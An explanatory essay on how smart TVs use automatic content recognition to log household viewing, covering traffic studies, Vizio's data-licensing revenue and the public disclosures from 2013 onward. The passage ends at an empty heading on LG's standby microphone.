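# Smart-TV viewing surveillance and what it suggests about AI assistants funded by advertising

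## What is automatic content recognition, and how does a television use it?

Automatic content recognition (ACR) is software that identifies what a television is showing. It takes small samples of the picture or sound, turns each sample into a short code, and compares the codes with a library of known programmes, films and advertisements. Shazam, the phone app that names a song from a few seconds of audio, works in much the same way. On a television, ACR produces a running record of what a household watched and when. Television makers and their partners use this record to recommend programmes, measure audiences and target advertisements.

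Smart TVs are televisions that connect to the internet and run apps such as Netflix without an extra box. *Watching the Watchers*, a 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University, reports that about 82% of US households have one. Each set runs an operating system, and "TV platform" refers to both that system and the company behind it: Samsung with Tizen, LG with webOS, Roku with Roku OS, and Vizio with Vizio OS (formerly SmartCast). Eight operating systems account for about 95% of the smart TVs in the United States, so a few companies decide what nearly all of them can record.

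*Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* (Wood, 2026) describes a smart TV as a platform that keeps earning money after the sale. That makes it a natural precedent for AI assistants, the conversational products built on large language models, now that some of them also carry advertising.

### The television's record and the app's record

Netflix keeps a log of what people watch on Netflix. An app may also contain code from an outside tracking company, which researchers call third-party tracking. Both kinds of tracking are limited to activity within the app. ACR is part of the TV's operating system, so in principle it covers whatever appears on the screen, from any source. *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "second-party tracking" for tracking that the TV platform does itself.

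*Testing Smart TV Tracking* (Côté, 2026) describes a test at the product-review laboratory RTINGS, in which testers played Netflix on a Samsung television and monitored its network traffic. The television sent data to a Samsung ACR server in regular spikes, which disappeared when the testers turned off the relevant setting. It also sent data to Netflix's own logging server, and this continued whether the setting was on or off. Samsung's recognition and Netflix's logging are separate, so declining one does not stop the other.

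A television maker needs recognition software to identify what is playing because, as Rijo (2026) explains in *ACR*, the maker has only the pixels and not their source. A cable box, for example, sends a finished picture through the HDMI socket (the standard connector for outside devices) with no label identifying the programme.

### From the screen to the viewing log

An ACR provider takes in broadcast feeds, streaming programmes and advertisements, and computes a fingerprint for each short segment. A fingerprint is a compact code derived from a sample of picture or sound. The television later computes fingerprints of whatever it is showing in a compatible way, so the same moment of the same programme produces a code close enough to the stored one for a computer to match them.

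Vizio engineer Neumeier explained how the company's televisions sample the screen for the article *Smart TVs like Samsung, LG and Roku are tracking everything we watch*. Once a second, the set reads about two dozen square blocks of pixels scattered around the screen and converts them into a string of numbers. It then sends the string to Vizio along with identifiers for the television.

Two dozen patches are enough to recognize what is on screen, though too few to make a usable photograph. Suppose, for illustration, that the software reduced each of 24 blocks to one of 256 levels of brightness. There would be 256 to the 24th power possible codes, or roughly a 6 followed by 57 zeros. Real pictures produce only a small fraction of those codes, and a working system has to accept near matches because compression and picture settings alter the values. Even so, a few consecutive seconds that all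 match the same episode leave little doubt about what is playing.

The television then sends the fingerprints to a server. Anselmi and colleagues studied this step from outside, by routing Samsung and LG sets through their own Wi-Fi access points and recording the traffic in hour-long sessions. Encryption hid the contents, so they looked for servers with "acr" in their names and checked that the sets contacted them at regular intervals and that this contact changed with the privacy settings. The LG set in Britain contacted a single family of servers, in Amsterdam, belonging to Alphonso, the company that runs LG's advertising arm. The Samsung set used four of Samsung's own addresses, with servers in London, Amsterdam and New York. Only one of the four seemed to receive fingerprints, since its traffic rose when the set was showing broadcast television or a picture from an HDMI input. The researchers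 inferred, partly from their names, that the other three were used for logging and for keeping the connection open.

A server compares the incoming fingerprints with the library. When it finds a match, it adds a line to what Rijo calls a viewing log. Each line records a device identifier, an IP address (the number that identifies a home's internet connection), a code for the programme or advertisement, and the time. For example, the log might show that a television had a football match on at 8.14 in the evening, a car commercial at 8.16 and a film on another channel from 8.17. Samsung lists similar data on its support page: programmes viewed, the time spent on them, identifiers for the set and the IP address.

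The television's brand, a company it controls or an independent firm may hold this log. Samsung runs its own recognition, LG relies on Alphonso, which it controls, and Vizio has a data subsidiary, Inscape. Sony has used Samba TV, an independent firm that says 24 television brands carry its software. Few television menus use the term ACR. Côté found it under "Viewing Information Services" on Samsung sets, "Interactive Service" on TCL's and "Samba Interactive TV" on Sony's.

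### How often a set samples, and how often it sends

Samsung has told advertisers that its software captures a frame every 500 milliseconds, or 7,200 an hour. Rijo reports that Texas, in its petition against the manufacturer Hisense, alleged that the technology could capture images at the same rate. LG's advertising arm gave an interval of 10 milliseconds in its privacy policy, which works out at 360,000 captures an hour.

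Those figures are capture rates from company documents. Anselmi and colleagues observed far lower sending rates. The LG set contacted its ACR server every 15 seconds, and the Samsung set did so once a minute, with a larger burst about every five minutes. The researchers concluded that both makers' sets save up samples and send them in batches. At the documented capture rates, an LG batch would cover 1,500 captures and a Samsung batch 120, so counting only the Samsung set's once-a-minute transmissions would understate its sampling rate by a factor of 120.

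A higher capture rate does not necessarily mean that more data leaves the house. LG nominally samples fifty times as often as Samsung, yet the Samsung set sent up to twice as much data to its ACR servers. The volume evidently depends more on what the software keeps from each sample and how much it compresses the result than on how often it samples.

Vizio's figures allow a different check. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable and Monetary Relief* (2017) cites Vizio's statement that its software captured up to 100 billion data points a day from more than 10 million televisions. That is up to 10,000 data points per set per day, or about 2.8 hours of viewing at one fingerprint a second.

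That is a plausible amount of television for one evening, which suggests that a "data point" was one second's fingerprint. If each of the two dozen pixel blocks had counted as a data point, the same total would cover only about seven minutes a day. The estimate is an upper limit because it divides "up to" 100 billion by "more than" 10 million. But it fits a system that followed ordinary viewing more or less continuously, not one that took occasional readings.

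### Picture or sound?

ACR can work from sound or images, and makers differ in which they use. In November 2026 the technology site The Verge published the results of a survey that put 17 yes-or-no questions to 11 makers of televisions and streaming devices. Seven answered, and *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026) collects their responses. LG said it uses only audio fingerprints, which the television's internal soundboard generates, and captures no images. Apple said its streaming box does not use ACR. Google said its Google TV system does not use ACR to capture what is on the screen, but that the companies building the sets may install their own recognition software.

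LG denies that its televisions record the room when they use audio for ACR. According to *Is your LG TV spying on you?* (Sood, 2026), the company says that voice processing starts only when the viewer activates it, and that ACR records neither the screen nor conversations. If the fingerprints come from the soundboard, as LG says, the television samples the programme's soundtrack on its way to the speakers, and ACR does not need a microphone.

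LG's 10-millisecond figure lends this a little support. Most television runs at between 24 and 60 pictures a second, so each picture stays up for more than 16 milliseconds, and software sampling the screen every 10 milliseconds would often capture the same picture twice. Sound has no such limit, and engineers routinely cut it into slices of about 10 milliseconds, called frames. Reading LG's "frames" as slices of sound is only an inference from arithmetic, but it would reconcile an older LG document that mentions frames with a newer statement that rules out images.

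Samsung's position is less clear. It told The Verge that its televisions do not capture or store "screenshots, screen recordings, or video recordings", and its support page refers instead to "unique signatures". But its privacy policy for Taiwan says the set "transfers video snippets or TV tuner information" to determine what customers watched. "Snippets" may be a loose word for fingerprints, or the practice may have changed between the policy, dated February 2024, and the statement to The Verge in late 2026. Outsiders cannot check what the televisions send because the data is encrypted.

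Part of the dispute is over the word "screenshot". To compute a fingerprint from a picture, software must first read at least part of that picture from the set's memory, and lawyers for the state and the company will describe that step differently. The network traffic supports the makers' account on the narrower question of what leaves the house. Sending 7,200 full pictures an hour would require a heavy, steady upload, but Côté saw small, regular bursts from the sets whose ACR traffic was identifiable, which fits sending codes much better than sending pictures.

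The use of fingerprints instead of screenshots should give viewers little reassurance. A fingerprint does protect some things a screenshot would expose, such as the text of an email on a connected laptop. But if a programme is in the library, its fingerprint identifies it as well as a picture would, because that is what the fingerprint is designed to do. TechSpot's *Samsung updates TV software to clarify how it tracks what you watch* points out that matches accumulate into a detailed log of viewing even though nobody stores the footage.

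### Why a fingerprint is not anonymous

A fingerprint is essentially a hash, a string that a formula produces from some content and that nobody can easily turn back into the original. The ACR provider can still identify the content by looking up the fingerprint in a library of fingerprints with titles attached, though companies often present such codes as if they concealed it. Anselmi and colleagues warn against treating this data as anonymous just because the television sends a hash instead of the raw picture, and cite FTC staff who made the same argument about hashing in general.

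According to the FTC, Vizio's software collected other data along with the code, including the set's IP address, its MAC addresses (fixed numbers that identify a piece of network hardware), the strength of its Wi-Fi signal and the Wi-Fi access points nearby. Vizio supplied IP addresses to a data aggregator, a company that links such identifiers to households and sells facts about them. The aggregator could then add sex, age, income, marital status, household size, education, home ownership and home value. Vizio's contracts forbade its data customers to re-identify people by name, but a record can describe a family quite closely without a name.

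Companies can also link ACR data to named people. Digiday's *WTF is automatic content recognition?* notes that they can tie the data to an email or street address, and so to profiles they already hold. Phones and laptops usually share an IP address with the television in the same home, so a company can use what the television showed to choose advertisements for those devices too. This is called cross-device targeting.

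Anselmi and colleagues ran their sessions with and without a user logged in to the television, and found practically the same servers, timing and volume of traffic. They suspect that the makers rely on the set's advertising identifier, its IP address or both, rather than a login.

A security flaw in Vidaa, a system on sets from Hisense, Toshiba and other brands, let the Northeastern researchers receive ACR results from other people's televisions. According to *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions*, which cites The Verge's report, each message contained an audio fingerprint, the input in use and a permanent identifier that the owner could not reset. The researchers collected data from more than a million sets in three hours. Vidaa confirmed the flaw and added a login requirement.

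Removing the identifiers would help, though perhaps less than one would hope, because what a person watches over months is distinctive. Anselmi and colleagues cite 2008 work by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who showed how to re-identify supposedly anonymous records in large datasets. Someone who knew a few of the things a household had watched, and roughly when, might be able to find its log among many from that alone.

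### Antenna, cable box, disc player, console, laptop

The software samples what reaches the panel or the sound output, so it works regardless of where the programme came from. The FTC alleged that Vizio's software tracked programmes from antennas, cable boxes, DVD players and plug-in streaming devices. It would therefore have logged the viewing of someone who only played discs and never opened an app on the set.

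Anselmi and colleagues measured ACR traffic in six situations: the home screen left idle, a broadcast channel through the antenna, the maker's own free streaming channels, Netflix or YouTube in their apps, a laptop or games console on HDMI, and a phone or laptop mirrored over Wi-Fi. In Britain, traffic was heaviest for the antenna and HDMI. Peaks in the other situations were up to twelve times smaller, which the researchers took to mean that the set was probably not sending fingerprints. In the United States, traffic was also heavy for the maker's own streaming channels.

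The HDMI result is the one most likely to surprise owners, because few people expect a television to track what it displays when they use it as a laptop monitor. In these sessions, the laptop was browsing the web and playing YouTube videos. A spreadsheet or a family video would match nothing in a library of published programmes, but the television can't determine that in advance, so it may well sample the screen and send the data before the server finds no match.

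The low readings for Netflix and YouTube probably have little to do with technology, since the picture from an app reaches the panel like any other. Anselmi and colleagues suggest the cause is copyright concerns or the wishes of the app companies; Netflix in particular prefers to keep sole control over how its audience is measured. If so, the gaps in coverage depend on the bargaining power of the companies that supply the programmes. Viewers who stay inside a big streaming app escape the platform's recognition only as a side effect, and the app still logs them.

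Côté's 2026 results may be consistent with those of Anselmi and colleagues. On a newer LG set, he recorded regular spikes in traffic while it sat idle, during Netflix, YouTube and Plex, and during a video from a USB stick. The spikes were much larger and more frequent when a PlayStation 5 or a laptop was on HDMI. Anselmi and colleagues also saw low-level contact during app viewing but did not count it as fingerprints, and Côté could not see what his spikes contained either. Both found much more traffic with HDMI than with apps. In the Northeastern study of 12 sets from ten makers, every set with ACR traffic scanned antenna broadcasts, ACR also covered HDMI, and third-party apps produced almost no ACR traffic. These results suggest that ACR covers antenna and HDMI viewing, while the evidence that it covers apps such as Netflix is weak and may vary by model.

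### How the software got into the sets, 2011 to 2014

ACR was used to identify music before it was used for television. Shazam extended its song-matching to television programmes in 2011, and in the same year a company called Flingo introduced a version for smart TV apps that identified content from the picture. In 2012 the satellite broadcaster DirecTV and the app maker Viggle expanded the use of ACR in television, and Samsung worked with the recognition firm Enswers to build it into its sets. LG followed in August 2013 with LivePlus, a feature that used software from Cognitive Networks. Sony partnered with Flingo that year, around the time Flingo renamed itself Samba TV. Anselmi and colleagues date adoption by Vizio and Roku to 2014.

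Rijo describes the early sales pitch as interactivity. A set that could tell which programme was on could offer something to go with it. Vizio called its version "Smart Interactivity" and described it in the settings menu as enabling "program offers and suggestions". The FTC later alleged that Vizio had supplied no such offers on most of its televisions for more than two years, while continuing to collect viewing data.

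According to the FTC, from February 2014 Vizio also installed the software remotely on televisions that people had already bought without it. Vizio's supplier was Cognitive, the company behind LG's LivePlus. In August 2015 Vizio bought the company outright and made it the basis of Inscape. By then, Vizio was licensing its customers' viewing records to other companies.

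## How do viewing records become money?

The most detailed public account of the trade in viewing records is the complaint that the FTC and New Jersey filed against Vizio in 2017. Vizio settled, so no court tested the allegations, but the company has since described the same business to its shareholders. According to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), Vizio licenses some of the data from its televisions to measurement companies, advertising agencies and advertising-technology firms.

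The complaint alleges that Vizio licensed viewing records for individual televisions, with each line of a report covering one set and listing the programmes and commercials it had shown, the channel, the time and the duration. For the household in the earlier example, the report would list the football match and then the car commercial at 8.16 in the evening. In a notice for businesses, the FTC stressed that these records were not summaries of national viewing trends.

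### From an IP address to a household profile

A viewing log contains nothing about who lives in the house, so the data aggregator matched the TV's IP address to a household and sent traits such as age, income and education to the companies that had licensed the viewing data. The car maker's analysts might learn, for example, that a married 45-year-old graduate with a high income and an expensive house had the commercial on screen at 8.16.

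Vizio's contracts barred the companies using the viewing data from learning the person's name. But the aggregator had to identify the household before it could look up its income, so at least one company in the chain knew whose home it was. The contracts kept the name separate from the viewing log, and the household was not a party to them.

The chain was often longer. AdExchanger's *Vizio Suit Forces Agencies And Vendors To Rethink Their Use Of Smart-TV*, published in the months after the settlement, reports that most advertising agencies did not deal with Vizio directly and relied on vendors that used its data. Vizio's records would probably have gone to a vendor, which sent the results to an agency, which showed them to the car maker.

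### How the uses widened

By May 2014, three months after the software reached its televisions, Vizio was supplying viewing records to companies that measure how many people watch what. It gave each company a permanent identifier for every television. The identifiers differed from company to company, so two customers could not merge their files just by matching identifiers.

In May 2015 Vizio added a second use for the records, measuring whether advertisements worked. Customers for this service received IP addresses, which let them link a household's television to its other devices. If a laptop on the same connection visited the car maker's website at 8.40, an analyst could count that visit in favour of the commercial at 8.16. The analyst could also check whether people who had seen an online advertisement for a programme later watched it. The customers used aggregate results to judge a campaign,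 but they needed household records to compute them. Unlike Vizio's separate identifiers, an IP address is the same for every company that receives it.

The third use, cross-device targeting, began in March 2016, when regulators were already investigating. Viewing records had mostly been used for statistics, but they could now change what a particular family saw on its phones and laptops.

The same second-by-second record could serve all three purposes. Vizio kept it indefinitely, so viewing data from 2014 could in principle be put to a use the company introduced two years later. Vizio also had a commercial reason to keep the data. AdExchanger reports that television ad buyers who modelled the effects of advertising needed more than six months of a manufacturer's viewing data before it was worth much to them.

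Vizio continued to target advertising after the lawsuit, although it now had to ask owners for consent before collecting anything. By early 2023 it had a cross-device product called Household Connect, which could reach viewers both inside and outside the home. An executive told analysts on Vizio's earnings call that it was the company's fastest-growing type of advertising, though from a small base. The annual report also describes software that replaces a commercial on the television with a targeted one in real time, across multiple inputs. The household watching the football match might then see an advertisement for a different car from the one its neighbours see.

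### What Vizio earned from sets and from the platform

Vizio divides its accounts into two businesses. The device business sells televisions and sound bars. The platform business, Platform+, earns money from the company's software, data and audience. This includes income from advertisements on its free streaming service and home screen, licence fees for viewing data, and a share of the subscriptions people start through the set. Streaming companies also pay for a button on the remote control, and partners can pay to have their logos on the cartons in shops.

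The figures below are gross profits, meaning revenue minus the direct cost of what Vizio sold, before salaries, marketing and research. Vizio counts each television used over the internet with its current operating system in the past 30 days as an "active account", so the last column is effectively income per set.

| Period | Device gross profit | Platform gross profit | Platform revenue per active set, per year |
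|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $184.5 million | $111.9 million | $12.99 |
| 2021 | $115.7 million | $210.6 million | $21.68 |
| 2022 | $16.0 million | $296.5 million | $28.30 |
| 2023 | –$8.6 million | $364.9 million | $32.48 |
| January to September 2024 | –$13.1 million | $302.7 million | $37.17 (year to September) |

In 2020 Vizio still made most of its gross profit from devices. In 2023 it sold them for slightly less than their direct cost (Vizio, 2024). In the third quarter of 2024, it had a gross loss of $6.7 million on devices and a gross profit of $115.8 million on its platform (Vizio, 2024).

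Vizio's operating expenses took up nearly all of its gross profit in 2023, and its net income was $28.2 million. The company was not getting rich on data, but without the platform it would have made a heavy loss.

### What Walmart and Fox paid for

Walmart agreed in February 2024 to buy Vizio for $2.3 billion. Morris (2024), in *Walmart's $2.3 billion purchase of TV maker Vizio isn't about TV sales*, describes advertising revenue as the main attraction. AdExchanger's *Vizio's Profitability Could Be A Boon For Walmart's Ads Business* reaches much the same conclusion from Vizio's earnings. Seth Dallaire, Walmart's U.S. chief revenue officer, cited both "great viewing experiences at attractive price points" and "a profitable advertising business that is rapidly scaling" when explaining the purchase, in a statement quoted by the trade site Strata-gee.

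The price is about $124 for each of Vizio's 18.5 million active sets, or nearly four years of platform revenue at the 2023 rate. A retailer may have more use for viewing records than a television maker. Walmart knows what its customers buy, so it could in principle check whether a household that saw a commercial later bought the product. This would add sales records to the second of Vizio's uses for viewing data.

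Roku, whose software runs on its own streaming devices and many brands of television, has gone further in the same direction. In the second quarter of 2026, its platform brought in $1.22 billion of its $1.35 billion in revenue, and devices brought in the remaining tenth, roughly (Advanced Television, *Roku Q2 revenue up 22% YoY*, 2026). In the third quarter, Roku had total revenue of $1.5 billion and a record profit of $183 million (Satin, *Revenue jumps 24% as Roku reports record profits in Q3 2026*, 2026).

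Roku took $727.4 million from advertisers that quarter and kept $459.4 million of it as gross profit (Rijo, 2026, *Roku ad revenue gains 23% to $727m as average impression price drops*). It delivered 33% more video advertisements than a year earlier, at an average price 7% lower, so the revenue growth came from showing people more advertisements.

Fox completed its $22 billion purchase of Roku on 6 November 2026 (Manfredi, 2026, *Fox Completes $22 Billion Roku Acquisition*). Fox said in its announcement that the deal gave it "superior reach, engagement and monetization capabilities". Roku had a little over 100 million households on its platform, so Fox paid somewhat more than $200 per household.

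Samsung and LG run the same kind of business. LG sells space on its home screen, which AdExchanger calls a premium placement, and advertisers can now buy that space through AI agents. Because both companies also sell many other electronics, Vizio's accounts show the economics of a television much more clearly.

### How much of the income comes from ACR?

Platform revenue, advertising revenue and income from ACR data are three different amounts, and press coverage often confuses them. For example, the abstract of *Roku's Platform Crosses 100 Million Users, Fueling Ad Business* (Welch, 2026) gives Roku's 2025 advertising revenue as $4.15 billion. That cannot be right, because Roku's advertising brought in $2.01 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after growing by 25%. The $4.15 billion is almost certainly total platform revenue, which includes subscriptions, and comes to about $40 a household.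 Advertising made up only 55% of platform revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

According to Vizio's accounts, advertising supplied $356.9 million of its $477.9 million in platform revenue in 2022. The other $121 million came from data licences, remote-control buttons and content distribution combined, so licensing ACR data brought in at most about a quarter of platform revenue.

Vizio's statements to analysts about the last quarter of that year imply a lower limit. Its platform income from sources other than advertising rose by 46% to $33 million, an increase of about $10 million. Data licensing grew by 55% and contributed more to the increase than either of the other two sources, so it must have supplied at least a third of it. If a 55% rise amounted to at least $3.5 million, licence fees must have reached nearly $10 million for the quarter. With about 17 million active sets, the fees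 were therefore worth roughly $2 to $8 per set per year. A deal with Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, accounted for part of the growth.

That estimate leaves out the money ACR makes by raising the value of the advertisements the platform sells. Vizio offers advertisers targeting based on ACR and evidence that their campaigns worked, and some of them presumably pay more or buy more as a result. Vizio does not report this revenue separately in its accounts, so ACR contributes more than the licence fees by an unknown amount.

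Vizio's televisions were on for 33.4 billion hours in 2022, but people spent only 17.4 billion of those hours on its streaming platform. The rest would include cable, antenna, discs and games consoles, for which the company has no app log. Vizio relies on automatic content recognition (ACR) to learn what was on during those remaining hours, which were nearly half the total.

Much of the advertising, however, would work without viewing records. When the insurer Geico sponsored a Halloween collection on Vizio's home screen, the placement could reach anyone who turned on the set, whatever they had been watching. Analysts cited by Rijo credit home-screen advertising for part of the recent rise in Roku's margins. Vizio also runs its own free streaming service, where it can count the audience in the ordinary way.

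### Do viewing records make televisions cheaper?

The industry's best defence is that this income pays for cheaper televisions and free channels. Vizio's finance chief described such a policy on a call with investors, saying that the company set prices with "customer lifetime value" in mind, meaning everything it expected to earn from a household over the years, and that viewing data informed those prices. A year later, Vizio told shareholders that "selective promotional pricing" supported its business model.

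Vizio's accounts partly support this. The company earned about $26 in device gross profit per television shipped in 2020 and lost about $2 per television in 2023. Both figures include sound bars, so they are approximate. Over the same period, platform gross profit rose by $253 million and device gross profit fell by $193 million. It looks as if Vizio gave up about three-quarters of its new platform profit through lower hardware margins.

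But some of that would probably have happened anyway. Pandemic demand had helped sales in 2020 and early 2021, and the annual report attributes the weak margins of 2022 partly to competition and the cost of shipping sound bars. It also attributes that year's fall in average prices to cheaper panels, the most expensive part of a television, so a low price is not in itself evidence of a subsidy.

Even if the whole change since 2020 was a discount, it saved the buyer about $28. The platform earned about $20 in gross profit per active set in 2023, so Vizio would recover the discount in less than a year and a half, and people generally keep a television for much longer than that. By a more generous calculation, if the platform had earned nothing, Vizio would have needed about $85 more per television in 2023 to reach the same gross profit, on average device revenue of around $250. The $85 is a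 little too high, since a company without a platform would not need advertising sales staff.

However, most of the $85 comes from advertisements and fees. The licence fees alone come to between $8 and $25 for each television Vizio shipped in 2022. That is a real saving for someone buying a cheap set, but it is much smaller than it would be if data accounted for the whole discount, as the defence implies.

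Every year in the table falls after the 2017 settlement, after which Vizio could collect viewing data only from sets whose owners had agreed. Its platform profits more than tripled under that rule, so whatever the data contributed to lower prices, Vizio did not need to collect it without asking.

The claim about free channels defends advertising better than it defends ACR. Vizio offered more than 290 free channels with advertisements in early 2024, and Roku spends part of its advertising income on licensed programmes for its own free service. Someone has to pay for those programmes, but broadcasters paid for free television for decades with contextual advertising, which depends on the programme and not on a stored profile of the household. Personalised advertising probably brings in more per viewer, but judging the claim requires knowing how much more.

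Expensive televisions are hard to reconcile with the defence that selling viewing data keeps prices low. In a comment under the FTC's 2017 notice, a reader named NotAWalletVoter argued that Vizio could undercut other brands because it had viewing data to sell, and that anyone who wanted privacy should pay more for a different make. Another reader replied that this assumed the other makes were not doing the same thing. Samsung, LG and Sony all sell televisions at the top of the market, and all three have put ACR software in their sets. If ACR only funded discounts, we would expect buyers who pay full price to be free of it. But manufacturers have a commercial incentive to track these buyers too, since advertisers have good reason to want to reach households that can afford a $3,000 television.

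Paying more is therefore not a reliable way to avoid ACR. Competition could still push some of the platform income into lower prices on expensive sets, but a saving of $30 would be hard to notice on a set that costs thousands.

Apple says its streaming box does not use ACR, which suggests that a company can sell a television product without it. The comparison with TV makers is limited because Apple does not have to cover the cost of a large panel. The owner's television may also still identify what the box sends it through the HDMI socket.

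In 2023 Telly, an American start-up, began offering a free 55-inch television with a second, narrower screen underneath for advertisements and other information. In return, people had to answer questions about their household and let the company collect data about their viewing. This makes the exchange much clearer than a setting called "Smart Interactivity" does. But the offer is weak evidence of what ACR is worth on an ordinary set, because Telly also gets a permanent advertising screen in the living room.

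## How did the public find out that televisions were watching?

Advertisers could read about viewing data in sales material, but most owners learned of it from a blogger, a few journalists, product testers and university researchers. Some of these outsiders recorded what a television sent over the home network, which can prove that data left the house, although encryption may hide what the data was. Others read documents that the manufacturer had written for customers or investors. Those documents describe what a company intends to collect, but they don't show whether a particular set collects it.

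Press reports often fail to distinguish ACR from tracking by apps and from voice capture, in which a microphone picks up speech in the room. The 2013 discovery that started the public argument involved none of the three.

### A British blogger and an LG set, 2013

Jason Huntley, an IT consultant in Yorkshire who blogged as DoctorBeet, found that his LG television had a setting called "Collection of watching info", which was on by default. He turned it off and recorded the television's network traffic to check whether the collection had stopped. According to Tom's Hardware's *LG Responds to Accusations That TVs Are Spying on Users*, the television sent information to LG every time he changed channel, whether the setting was on or off.

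LG had not encrypted the traffic, so Huntley could read it. He noticed that it included the names of files on his USB drive, which The Register's *You THINK you're watching your LG smart TV* (2013) called potentially embarrassing for some owners. To test this, he copied a dummy video file with an invented name to a USB stick, as Security Affairs describes. The name existed nowhere else, so if it appeared in the traffic, it must have come from the stick.

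It is less clear whether LG kept the file names. Huntley told reporters that LG's server acknowledged receiving the data. But Zeus News reports that the address the set was using returned a 404 error, the web's code for a missing page, and that the set did not send file names there in every test. Both accounts can be true, because a server has to receive a request before it can reply that the page is missing. The data reached LG's equipment, but a recording made in Yorkshire could not show what happened to it there.

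LG first said it was investigating. On 21 November it admitted that Huntley was right and promised a firmware update, according to Tom's Guide's *LG Smart TVs Found Snooping on Home Networks*. By the next day a second British blogger had found that LG sets also uploaded the names of files shared over the home network. LG's admission and the second blogger's similar finding make this one of the best-confirmed discoveries in this history.

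LG also argued that viewing history was not personal information. *Eroding trust*, an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called this view outdated because a company that logs viewing by device or IP address can later link it to a household. Vizio's dealings with its data aggregator soon showed that this could happen. The article also noted that LG said it collected the information to deliver more relevant advertisements, but also said it had never used owners' information for targeted advertising. LG may have meant that it used only general viewing figures, but it did not explain.

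Huntley's evidence points to a simpler kind of second-party tracking than ACR. The set could detect directly which channel it was tuned to and which files were on the drive, so it did not need fingerprints.

### Samsung's microphones, February 2015

The next alarm came from a sentence in Samsung's privacy policy warning owners that if they said anything personal or sensitive, it would be "among the data captured and transmitted to a third-party" through voice recognition (ITPro, *Samsung denies Smart TV could eavesdrop on users' conversations*). Many people took this to mean that the television sent their living-room conversations to a stranger. The third party was probably Nuance, a speech-recognition company that, as Huddleston (2015) noted, had announced a partnership with Samsung in 2012.

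Samsung replied that voice recognition was optional and that it encrypted customers' data. Its customer Q&A, *Smart TV Voice Recognition Concern*, explained that people had to accept a separate policy before the feature would work. Samsung also rewrote the main policy within days. According to SamMobile's *Samsung edits privacy policy* (2015), a microphone inside the television responded to a fixed set of commands, while users searched by pressing a button and speaking into the remote control.

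David Lodge, of the British security firm Pen Test Partners, then examined the traffic from a Samsung set. He found that it sent spoken commands and its MAC address over the internet unencrypted, and received the transcripts as plain text. SamMobile reported that his team could also reconstruct the audio and play it back. These findings contradicted Samsung's assurance about encryption, at least for the set he tested. But the audio they replayed was of voice commands, so the test is not evidence that the television uploaded ordinary conversation.

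Consumer Reports' *Samsung, LG, and Vizio smart TVs are recording* (2015) separated the two issues at the end of that month. It concluded that Samsung's televisions seemed simply to process voice commands on remote servers, much as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Echo do, but reported that sets from Samsung, LG and Vizio were collecting and sharing records of what people watched. The viewing records were a much better guide to where the business was going. Even so, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained to the FTC about Samsung's voice capture, according to its *FTC Reaches Settlement with VIZIO Over Smart TV Tracking*. The FTC's own case, two years later, concerned viewing records.

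### Vizio's viewing records, November 2015

Eight months after the Consumer Reports article, Julia Angwin of the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Vizio was tracking viewers through more than 10 million televisions. Her article *Own a Vizio Smart TV?* explained that the tracking feature, "Smart Interactivity", was on by default and that Vizio shared viewing habits with advertisers, who could then find the same people on their phones. Vizio described the data as "non-personal".

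Vizio had told investors about this before Angwin told the people who owned the televisions. In an October 2015 filing for a planned sale of shares, the company advertised "highly specific viewing behavior data on a massive scale" (quoted in Kaufman, 2015, *Vizio Smart TV Tracks Users’ Viewing, Shares with Advertisers*).

Angwin's description of cross-device targeting does not quite fit the FTC's chronology, which has the practice starting four months after her article. Vizio's data customers already had the IP addresses, so she may have been describing what they could do with them before Vizio offered targeting as its own service.

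According to the FTC's complaint, some owners first learned from a November 2015 news article that Smart Interactivity was on by default, and they complained to Vizio's customer service. By 19 November a California woman had sued the company, as *Popular TV Maker Spies on Customers, Lawsuit Claims* (Roberts, 2015) reported.

When Vizio installed ACR on older sets in February 2014, it showed a message saying that Smart Interactivity was now enabled and could be disabled in the settings. The message disappeared after a minute and did not mention viewing data. The FTC alleged that people who bought new sets from August 2014 saw no on-screen notice. Vizio first mentioned viewing data on the screen in March 2016, in a message that lasted 30 seconds. By then the company was under investigation, and it had described the data to investors five months earlier.

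### Product tests and tracker counts, 2018 and 2019

In February 2018 Consumer Reports published tests of five televisions, from Samsung, LG, Sony, Vizio and TCL (whose set ran Roku's software). All five could collect viewing data, and all five now requested permission during setup. The testers found the requests hard to understand, and owners who refused could lose useful functions. Since 2015 the complaint had shifted from owners not being asked to owners being asked in a way that many could not answer sensibly.

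The same tests revealed a security flaw in the Samsung and TCL sets that let an attacker change channels or turn up the volume from a distance. This drew most of the headlines, and Roku publicly disputed that its customers were at risk. The flaw was unrelated to ACR, and fixing it would not have reduced the collection of viewing data.

That July, Sapna Maheshwari reported in the *New York Times* article *How Smart TVs in Millions of U.S. Homes Track More Than What's On Tonight* that Samba TV, the recognition company formerly called Flingo, collected viewing data from 13.5 million American televisions, including sets from Sony, Sharp, TCL and Philips. Samba said that more than 90% of people agreed when its setup screen asked them to turn on Samba Interactive TV. The screen promised recommendations and special offers, while the full terms ran to more than 6,500 words. Samba also said that it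 followed the FTC's privacy guidelines and did not sell its data directly.

Unlike Vizio, Samba had asked viewers for permission, and 90% had agreed. But a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of informed consent when the invitation describes recommendations and the company's business is advertising data.

In 2019, academic researchers began studying televisions on a larger scale, focusing mostly on apps. In *Watching You Watch*, Hooman Mohajeri Moghaddam, Gunes Acar and colleagues built software that automatically installed and operated streaming channels, which let them test about a thousand on Roku and a thousand on Amazon's Fire TV. They found traffic to known tracking companies on 69% of the Roku channels and 89% of the Fire TV channels.

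For *Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices*, Jingjing Ren, Daniel Dubois and colleagues recorded traffic from 81 internet-connected household devices in American and British laboratories. Nearly all the televisions contacted Netflix, although the researchers had not set up a Netflix account on any of them. Such contact gives a company the household's IP address and suggests that a television is in use.

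These studies established that app trackers were common. Researchers took longer to give ACR traffic the same attention. Anselmi and colleagues subtitled their 2024 study of it "A First Look", about twelve years after Samsung began building ACR into its sets.

### LG and the standby microphone, 2026

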